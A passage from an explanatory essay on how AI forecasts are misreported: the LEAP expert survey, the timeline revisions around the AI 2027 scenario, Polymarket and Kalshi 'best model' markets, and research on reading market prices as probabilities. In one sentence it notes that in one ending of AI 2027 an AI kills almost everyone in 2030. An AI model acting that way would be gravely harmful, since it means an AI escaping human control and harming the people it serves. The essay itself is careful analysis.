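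As a remedy, titotal suggests first asking each person how likely each scenario is. A second question would ask either how likely the panel is to mostly choose that scenario, or what share of the panel would agree if the person turned out to be right. The institute could score the answers to the second question and publish the answers to the first as the experts' belief.

### A slow scenario with robots in it

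Bouchard raised a separate objection that the correction doesn't address. The slow scenario was the least progress respondents could choose, and it already included robots that load dishwashers. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and pointed out that even on Metaculus, where forecasters tend to expect fast progress, the median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Starting the scale so high could lead respondents to treat large advances as the minimum and push their answers upwards.

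One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that respondents were choosing the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered any outcome with less progress than it described. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. The author added that no single question can cover everything and that LEAP has others with a wider range.

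The reply is reasonable about the voting, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the answers. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give some respondents a less ambitious slow scenario and compare the results. Bouchard's estimate also looks too confident, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by May 2026 an AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Completing half of all eight-hour jobs no longer seems far-fetched, though the robots may well arrive later than in the scenario.

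The report's summary made the problem worse by describing slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", even though a world with robots making coffee in people's homes would also count as slow. Anyone who relied on the summary would have read the average expert's 28% for "slow" as the chance that AI would stall.

### The number after the correction

The new wording reached some general readers through the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who reproduced it on his blog that December. The wording is accurate but hard to follow, because it gives the average expert's estimate of the percentage of experts who will give a particular answer in 2030. A hurried reader could easily misread it as "23% of experts expect rapid progress", which is a fourth claim and also wrong. In the same report, 23% is also the share of experts who expected AI to master a difficult mathematics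 test by 2030, so the two figures are easy to mix up.

The institute's researchers have since asked economists and other groups about similar scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's newsletter summary of the same title gives the economists' chance of rapid progress as 14%. At least one question in the survey, about a large government programme to speed up AI, asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel most commonly selected. If the 14% came from a question of the same form, it is a forecast of the panel's most common choice, and the economists' own probability of rapid progress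 could be lower.

LEAP's two-part question from 2026 is clearer. It asked whether a milestone would be reached before 2100, and in what year. The Forecasting Research Institute defined the milestone as more than half of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists. This either happens or doesn't, so the answer to the first part really is a probability. The forecast year, though, is when a majority will agree, which could be some time after the first system that meets the definition appears. The newsletter's heading, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", leaves out the panel's vote.

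## A spread of dates reported as one year: AI 2027 and the panel's 2050

The heading on LEAP's AGI forecast omits the spread of dates as well as the panel's vote. It gives only 2050, but the experts' forecast stretched across most of the century and allowed a 20% chance that the vote wouldn't happen before 2100. Newspapers had made a similar mistake in January 2026 with *AI 2027*, a widely read story about how AI might develop. *AI 2027* is a small team's forecast rather than a crowd's, but the team documented the press's mistakes in unusual detail, and journalists could make the same mistakes with any forecast that spreads its probability over many years.

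### What the authors expected

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over a leading company's coding in early 2027 and then its research. About a year later, it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Co-author Eli Lifland has a strong forecasting record, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

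The year in the title was roughly the authors' modal year, the one they thought likeliest. Their medians were later.

| Author | Modal year in April 2025 | Median year for AGI in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 or close to it | 2031 |
| Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean | 2027 or close to it | late 2020s or early 2030s |

Even Kokotajlo, with a median of 2028, gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

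When AI 2027 launched, Alexander gave Kokotajlo's mode and median in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and said that the rest of the team had later medians. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

### A delay in the newspapers

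At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, released a new mathematical model of AI progress and a website where people could try it. Newspapers reported this as a change of mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034, and reported a delay of about three years.

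In January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the team's old modal year with a different kind of number from the new model. Comparing a mode with a median can create an apparent delay even when nobody has changed their mind. The invented forecast has a modal year of 2030 and a median of 2056. If a journalist reported the mode one year and the median the next, readers would think the milestone had slipped by 26 years.

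Kokotajlo and Lifland really had changed their minds, though by less than the comparison suggests. These are their medians for AGI:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year means the middle of that year, as Lifland assumes for his own graph of these dates, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years since publication and Lifland's three and a half. Comparing Lifland's new median with the year in the title gives a delay of seven and a half years, but his median was already four years later than the title when the story came out.

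The newspapers' new dates weren't true medians either. The project's website showed what the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of the model's results. Suppose a task has two stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But both stages will be short only 36% of the time, and the median for the whole task is six years.

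The four newspapers also presented the dates as Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default. The website explained this in the corner of the page, but the project has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs to avoid confusion.

The correction also says the Guardian implied that the team had been confident about 2027, which seems harsh. The article calls 2027 a "most likely" guess and says that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a little later, so a careful reader could have worked out that 2027 was the wrong starting point for measuring the delay. The Independent's figure of three years also had a reasonable source, since the project had announced that the new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the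 old one. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but their readers couldn't tell by how much or whose forecasts they were.

The authors admit that the comparison was "tricky", because they hadn't prominently published their old medians or their new modes. They wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied, denying that anything was wrong with its article.

### 2027 again

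The dates soon moved earlier. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an AI-generated news story, reported that the authors had moved their median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The headline is about AGI, but the dates are for an earlier stage, AI that could replace human software engineers. The authors also don't have a single median, as their next update showed.

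In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave separate forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
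| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model. A reader who saw only their medians would think they disagreed by about two years, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. All these dates are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically possible. The forecasters acknowledged that they hadn't made this clear before and hadn't all been assuming the same thing.

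The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much help by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will also outperform top experts at virtually every task, and so be able to automate all white-collar work. In January, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that second milestone by December 2030, and Lifland by January 2035. By the end of the year, readers who had taken the delay reported in newspapers as settled had a badly outdated picture of the forecasts.

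The full title of the November update adds *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which again puts a single year in front of a range of probabilities. At least one well-informed reader shortened the forecast in the same way. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes the 35–65% range correctly and then sums it up: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." But the low end of that range, 35%, is well short of a prediction that something will happen, and the forecasters normally use "superintelligence" for a later stage than the one they gave those odds for.

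Journalists can also report only the early end of a forecast. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This wording is harder to get wrong, since it would be true whether an expert gave next year a 5% chance or a 60% chance. For the same reason, it gives readers very little to plan with.

### Did the title ask for it?

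Despite the authors' complaints, readers who took 2027 as a prediction were hardly careless. The authors called their story *AI 2027* and wrote that it represented their "best guess" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time that median moved later, he says, shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. He adds that they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. Superintelligence arrives on nearly the same schedule in both endings, though, so they show uncertainty about what AI will do to people but hardly any about when superintelligence will arrive. When someone asked whether the team had picked an early date to frighten people,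 Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

Lifland has also defended using a modal year, as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. By Alexander's description, the scenario narrowly meets the first condition. Whether the authors were open enough is harder to judge. They warned in the introduction that the scenario was one of many possible futures, but added the sentence about modes and medians only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Until then, readers had to find the figures elsewhere, such as in Alexander's post. Newspaper journalists who wrote about a delay had less excuse than readers in April, because the note had been added by then.

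The way the team wrote the story probably also made it faster than their own forecasts. Lifland says they generally chose what seemed most likely for the most important developments, and they now think they should perhaps have included more surprises. In the two-stage project example, each stage is most likely to take one year, so a story written this way would finish in two years, although the project has a 64% chance of taking longer. Delays in real projects can be very long, but a stage can't save more time than it was expected to take. A reader who finds every step believable could easily come away with a date that is too early.

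Some critics think the title will damage the authors' credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully. Others reply that it is prudent to warn people about a danger that could come soon, even if the chance of that is below 50%. That is a good argument for publishing the scenario, but a title such as *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would also have conveyed the warning. Kokotajlo ranked that option third at the time, and he now thinks it is the only one of his top three that would have been better than *AI 2027*.

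The title explains why people thought the team was sure about 2027. It can't explain why newspapers credited Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo.

### Four chances in ten by 2050

LEAP's organisers gave readers most of the information they needed, but the problem was the heading. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

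The dates all depend on the 80%. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply:

$$P(\text{by year } y) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } y \mid \text{before 2100})$$

For 2050 this is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
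| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 row assumes that the conditional probability rises steadily from 50% for 2050 to 75% for 2065. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. That 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, so it falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057.

The heading in the institute's newsletter describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Most people who know what a median is would take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050, but the experts' answers suggest about 40%. The text below the heading states the condition, but readers who stop at the heading, or copy the date from it, will miss it.

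A Korean blog post by Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, shows how easily the condition drops out, even when a writer pays close attention to what the experts were forecasting. Lee asks in the title whether anyone will be able to score the prediction "AGI 2027", which comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Lee rightly complains that Benaich never defines AGI, praises LEAP for writing its definition down first, and repeats that definition. But the post's opening summary gives LEAP's median as 2050 without mentioning the 80%, as though the experts had been sure it would happen.

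The overall chances in the table are only an illustration, because multiplying two group medians may not give the median of the individual experts' overall chances. For example, three experts might give AGI before 2100 a chance of 100%, 80% and 50%, and put the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 20% respectively. The group medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances are 50%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 50%. If the first and third experts swapped their second answers, the group medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would fall to 25%.

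Multiplying the medians gives exactly the right median if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also give it the highest chance of coming by 2050. That seems plausible, so 40% may not be far off. The institute could find the exact median by multiplying each expert's answers together first and then taking the median of the results.

The seven years between 2050 and 2057 matter less than the spread of dates. On these figures, there is a 20% chance that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI by 2039, when someone who is 30 today will be 43, and a 40% chance that it won't have done so by the end of 2065. A person deciding how to train or save would want to know both chances, which can't be worked out from 2050 or 2057 alone.

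### Two kinds of AGI on one page

Readers who look up the definition of AGI will find two in the same newsletter. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote defines the date of AGI as the first year in which an AI product on the market beats the best human at nearly all non-physical work.

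An AI that translated better than nine in ten professional translators, but worse than the best, would be good enough for that occupation under the first definition but not the second. An AI that beat the best person at nearly everything but cost ten times as much would meet only the second. The footnote also leaves out the panel's vote.

The newsletter doesn't explain the difference, but the experts more likely saw the detailed wording in the main text. The wording affects any comparison with Lifland's team, whose last milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is closer to the footnote. If the experts answered the main-text version, they gave a later date than the team for a standard that is lower in most respects. They also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some may have changed their minds since.

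## Betting markets on which company has the best AI model

An AGI forecast may take decades to settle, but some of Polymarket's AI markets settle within weeks. In these, traders bet on which company will have "the best AI model" at the end of a given month. The winner is the company whose chatbot is top of one public leaderboard at noon on a particular day. Some news outlets treat the odds as a ranking of the companies' abilities, which is much broader than what the traders are betting on.

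### The rules behind "best"

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces Polymarket's rules for August 2025, when people traded $7.5 million on the question. Polymarket would check the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 August and pay out on the company whose model had the highest score with "style control" switched off. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI. Mousterou (2025) described the same leaderboard and tie-break in a post about the January 2025 market.

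On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores shows how often users would prefer one model to the other. Leaving tied votes aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

where *s* is each model's score. A lead of 100 points means that users would choose A about 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points means 51.4%. A company can therefore win the whole market with a model that users prefer 51 times in 100.

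The votes measure which replies visitors to one website prefer for the requests they happen to type. A voter may not notice that a fluent answer is false. Someone choosing a model for work would also care about its price, its reliability and whether it can carry out a long programming task alone, and a vote between two chat replies is little help in judging any of these.

Voters tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points. Style control estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores. Without it, a company can win partly because its chatbot lays out answers attractively. The case for leaving it off is that formatting is part of what users get, and scoring the raw votes requires fewer statistical assumptions.

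Polymarket runs a second version of the market with style control on. In February 2026, people traded $854,000 on that version (covered in Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?*) and $22.5 million on the version with style control off. Their titles refer to "the #1 AI model" and "the best AI model" respectively, so readers can't tell from the titles which version uses style control.

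The rules have since become a little more sensible. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows that the year-end market resolves by leaderboard rank, then by unrounded score, and then by alphabetical order if companies are still tied.

商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, explains that Kalshi's market on the best coding model settles on programming tests from LiveBench rather than on votes, and that LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't succeed by memorising answers. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. A company could correctly be judged the winner in this market and a loser in Polymarket's on the same day.

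### GPT-5 and the changes of leader

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research centre, reported that the model's most sophisticated version took first place on the leaderboard across all categories. The August market depended on scores more than three weeks later with style control off, and a model that leads with style control on can trail without it. Someone who read the newsletter without knowing this could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was about to win the market.

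This can cause price moves that are easy to misread. Suppose traders expect a new model to win and pay 80 cents for its company's contract. On launch day the model leads by five points with style control on and trails by five with it off. Traders who know the rules sell at once, and the price drops to 15 cents. A journalist who sees only the price might report that the launch was a flop, although the model is about as good as traders expected.

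Even when everyone understands the rules, the lead doesn't last long. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* shows that Google won the January 2026 market with style control on. In February Google lost both versions of the market, and Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?* shows that Anthropic won the larger one. Prices in later markets swung from Anthropic back to Google.

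| Market | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 (price on 3 January) | 83% | 2% | 13% |
| End of February 2026 (outcome) | lost | won | lost |
| End of June 2026 (price before it closed) | 11% | 85% | – |
| End of October 2026 (price in mid-October) | 70% | 23% | under 1% |

The October prices come from *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, a short Taiwanese news item (吳, 2026). It presents the prices as the market's judgment of how strong the technology giants are at developing AI, and says Google's lead will give the company a more important role in AI worldwide. It gives the closing date but does not mention a leaderboard.

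OpenAI's price of below 1% meant only that traders didn't expect an OpenAI model to have the highest score on 31 October. The market pays only for first place, so even a company that is strong in AI can have a price near zero. The same article reports that Meta's chance more than doubled, from about 1.5% to 3.5%, after it released its Muse Wonder models, but traders still thought Meta would almost certainly lose.

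*Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (Celtic, 2026), an article from a Brazilian sports outlet, reported that people had traded $8.7 million on who would have the best AI of 2026, with Claude in the lead. Its headline described this as a market on who will "dominate" AI that year. Polymarket's year-end market depends on one check at noon on 31 December, so a company could lead for eleven months and still lose if a rival released a better chatbot in late December.

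商傳媒's article on the Kalshi market explains the rules well but misinterprets the price. It says that a price near 60 cents for Anthropic shows that traders see the company as two points ahead. But the two points are the gap between the leading models' test scores, and the price doesn't measure the size of a lead. Traders could pay 60 cents for a company with a tiny lead if they expected no new models before the deadline, or for a company far ahead if they expected several.

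The article also reports that an eight-member panel disagreed with the traders. Its median forecast was 35% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for companies that Kalshi hadn't listed. If one of those companies won, all nine contracts on sale would pay nothing. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, already had the fifth-best model. A reader who saw only the nine prices might not have realised that all nine companies could lose.

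### Large sums on hopeless companies

The amount traded can also mislead. In January 2026, people traded $29.0 million on the version of Polymarket's question with style control off. According to Accrue, $7.5 million of that was in the losing contract for Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. In February, only about a sixth of the trading was in the contract for the winner, Anthropic.

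Polymarket Explorer lists a trade on GPT-5's release date in which someone bought 5,000 "No" contracts at 99.9 cents each. That person staked $4,995 to win $5, much as a saver might put money in a bank for a small return. Trades like this can push up the total for a contract that nobody expects to pay out. A headline about millions of dollars bet on AI is therefore weak evidence that much thought went into the forecast.

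At one point, only 89 people had traded in Polymarket's year-end market, for a total of $10,000. Markets this thin have the same problems on topics other than AI.

### What 85 cents says about the traders

In the June 2026 market, Anthropic's contract cost 85 cents. This doesn't necessarily mean that the traders, on the whole, thought Anthropic had an 85% chance, though most readers would take it that way. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), by the Northwestern University economist Charles Manski, showed this using a few simple assumptions: each trader has a fixed sum to bet, traders' views don't depend on their wealth, nobody is big enough to move the price, and everyone cares only about expected profit.

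Under those assumptions, a trader bets everything on whichever side looks profitable. At a Yes price of 85 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 86% puts all their money on Yes, and so does someone who is certain. Someone who thinks it is 84% puts everything on No.

Let *p* be the price of Yes and *F* the share of the money bet on it. A dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so

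$$\frac{F}{p} = \frac{1-F}{1-p}, \qquad \text{which gives } F = p$$

A price of 85 cents therefore means that 85% of traders think the chance is above 85% and the other 15% think it is below, but their average belief could be anywhere from about 72% to about 98%. It is lowest (0.85 × 0.85) if the first group is only just above 85% and the second group thinks the event is impossible. It is highest (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.85) if the first group is certain and the second is only just below 85%. In general, at a price of *p* dollars, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

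| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cents | 1% | 21% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 60 cents | 36% | 84% |
| 70 cents | 49% | 91% |
| 85 cents | 72% | 98% |

The range is widest at 50 cents, where a reader might expect the price to be most balanced. Readers also can't tell from the price how much traders disagree. The price can be the same when all the traders think the chance is close to 85% as when most are certain of Yes and the rest are certain of No.

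Manski warned that his results depended on his assumptions. If richer traders have different views from poorer ones, for example, the price gives more weight to the richer traders' views. He suggested that researchers who want to know what people believe should consider asking them directly and rewarding accuracy. Metaculus and LEAP work roughly this way, although the rewards vary. Asking people directly also lets the organisers show how much they disagree.

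Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything on a tiny advantage. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz considered traders who dislike risk and so bet more as the gap between their belief and the price grows. In their simplest model, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys

$$x = y\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

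A negative number of Yes contracts means a bet on No. At a price of 85 cents, a trader who thinks the probability of Yes is 86% stakes about a fifteenth of their money, while one who is certain of Yes stakes all of it. Purchases and sales have to cancel out across all traders. If traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, this happens only when the price equals the average belief.

Other attitudes to risk gave slightly different answers. When traders' beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. Manski had offered his assumptions as a possible "best-case scenario" for reading prices, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them a worst case.

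They also compared prices on a betting exchange with forecasts from an online contest, in which an average of 1,320 people per American football game gave their probability that a team would win. The prices were close to the average forecast, and where they differed, the prices were further from 50%. This is good evidence that the extreme cases in Manski's range are rare, though it concerns sport, where fans have years of results to learn from.

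Wolfers and Zitzewitz probably have the stronger argument about AI markets, though they note some exceptions. Prices can stray from traders' average beliefs when they are close to zero or one dollar, when opinions are unusually divided, or when traders enjoy risk. The best-model markets have many contracts priced near zero, and people certainly disagree about AI. There is no known survey of these traders' beliefs, so nobody can check how close Anthropic's price of 85 cents was to their average.

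Researchers have to compare prices with outcomes to find out whether traders were right, because even a perfect measure of traders' beliefs wouldn't show that.

### How often the prices come true

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did this on a very large scale, with 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Le estimated how far each kind of market departs from good calibration with the formula

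$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the price and *p*\* is how often contracts at that price pay out. Prices are well calibrated when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is above 1, the prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders win less often. If *b* is below 1, the prices are too extreme.

Political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50%. In the week before a political market on Kalshi closed, the calibration slope *b* was 1.83, so a 70-cent contract had about an 83% chance of paying out if the intercept *a* was close to zero. Sports and cryptocurrency prices were much closer to the true frequencies in the last two days before closing. Weather prices were too extreme shortly before closing, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast.

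Le's comparison leaves out technology markets. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into sport, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches went into "Other", a category that held 42.5% of the contracts but wasn't part of the comparison. Anthropic's price of 85 cents a few days before closing would imply a probability of about 96% if best-model markets behave like political ones, but about 86% if they behave like sports markets (both figures set *a* to zero). Le's results can't show which is closer, and AI companies may well attract the kind of loyal supporters that Le thinks could distort political prices.

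Newspapers cited an earlier study of prices as evidence that the exchanges are unreliable. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 markets on US politics during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. It found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

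Kalshi rejected the findings. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, its spokesman, Jack Such, said that the Vanderbilt University researchers had misunderstood prediction markets and that accuracy should mean calibration. He said Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that standard.

Such has a point about the percentages, which reflect how uncertain the events were. If an exchange is perfectly calibrated and its favourites all trade at 67 cents, they will win 67% of the time. The exchanges also offered different markets, so a lower percentage on Polymarket may partly reflect harder questions. But Le's study, which uses the measure Such prefers, found clear errors in Kalshi's political prices, which were by far the worst calibrated of the six categories.

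Joshua Clinton, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, replied that the paper wasn't mainly about accuracy. Clinton and Huang had found that contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different exchanges, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Good calibration on average wouldn't resolve these discrepancies. If a candidate trades at 55% on one exchange and 62% on another, a journalist has to choose which number to report, and at least one of them can't be the best available estimate.

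This study doesn't cover technology either, but the problem it identified could be worse for AI because the exchanges often take bets on different questions. A gap between Polymarket's price for the best model and Kalshi's price for the best coding model may reflect differences between the traders, between the votes and tests that settle the markets, or both.

### Traders who already know

Some of the traders whose bets set the market price may have inside information. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information, a technology news site, found that four of the accounts had made more than $13,000 between them. The account holders may have been lucky or good at reading public hints, but an employee who knew the release date would have made the same bets.

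Similar suspicions had arisen shortly before GPT-5's release, when traders put the chance that it would be out by 10 August at 75%. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* mentioned speculation that new accounts making large bets belonged to insiders. It also listed public reasons for the rise in the odds, including press leaks and a podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Readers couldn't tell from the price alone whether inside knowledge or public information had moved it.

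OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message from the executive Fidji Simo, had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in *WIRED*, notes that OpenAI hasn't said who the employee was or what the trades were. It is therefore unclear whether the trades concerned a new model.

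US prosecutors have also charged a Google software engineer over bets that made about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings, and the engineer allegedly used the company's own search data, according to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). The case isn't about AI models, but Google is one of the companies that traders bet on in the AI markets. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reported that the engineer's lawyers asked a court in September to dismiss the charges.

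Insider trading can make a price more accurate while it cheats the people on the other side of the trade. Suppose the public evidence gives a 40% chance that a company will release a model by Saturday, and the contract costs 40 cents. An employee who knows the launch is on Thursday buys 10,000 Yes contracts at an average of 65 cents, which drives the price up to 90 cents. On Thursday the contracts pay $10,000, a profit of $3,500 before fees.

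Readers who saw 90% on Wednesday got a much better forecast than the 40% they would have seen otherwise, with a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.36. But the $3,500 came from traders who had judged the public evidence correctly and had no way of knowing what the employee knew. A rival can also learn about the launch from the jump in price, which hurts the company.

Outside AI, a data firm found nine linked accounts that made $2.4 million from 80 bets on US military action in Iran, 98% of them correct, according to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*. If the owners had inside information, their trades would have improved the forecast by revealing secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) treats such leaks as a danger to the military. They are dangerous, but they are also why an outsider might find the prices useful.

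Insider trading may not make these markets more accurate. An employee may know when a model will come out without knowing what a rival will release the following week, so inside information is probably more useful in a market on launch dates than in one on the best model. Ordinary traders may stop taking part if they expect to lose to insiders, and the price would then no longer reflect what they know. Someone with influence over a launch could also bet against it and argue for a delay.

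Some AI markets are about facts that company insiders could easily know in advance. Around June 2026, traders put a 97% chance on the next Claude Mythos model scoring at least 1530 when it first appeared on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and a 3% chance on it scoring at least 1540. Together, the two prices implied a 94% chance of a score of at least 1530 but below 1540. Traders may have worked this out from public clues, but an employee who had seen early results would already have known the likely score.

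### Programs that trade

Automated forecasters now trade too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that give a model such as ChatGPT or Claude research tools and a series of instructions, then have it estimate the probability of an event. The founder of one company told Alexander that its program had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said its system had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by about 25%.

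The programs can make money consistently only if the prices, read as probabilities, are often wrong by more than the fees. Their trades push prices towards more accurate values, so their success is also a reason to trust future prices more, at least in the markets where the programs are active. Alexander doesn't say how much they trade on AI companies.

Alexander also used two of the systems to estimate the chance that Americans will have half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8 and produced an estimate of 7%. The other company's system produced 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's estimate was 5–10%. The close agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that 7% is right.

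Agreement between betting programs deserves some extra suspicion because many of them rely on the same few language models. If a model's estimate of how quickly Google releases new versions is wrong, every program built on it may place the same bad bet, and adding more such programs would do little to correct the error. A program built on Anthropic's Claude could also bet on whether Anthropic has the best model, and nobody reading the odds would know.

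## What election and weather forecasts show about reading a probability

A price of 85 cents may be close to what traders believe, but readers may still understand it differently. The closest experiments on how lay people understand a published probability are about elections, basketball and rain, so anything they suggest about AI forecasts is an inference.

### A small lead and a large chance

Suppose polls put a candidate on 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of 2 points, which means the result should fall within 2 points of the forecast about two times in three. Newspapers traditionally double the standard error, report a margin of error of 4 points and call the race a statistical tie. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate's chance of winning is

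$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-50}{s}\right)$$

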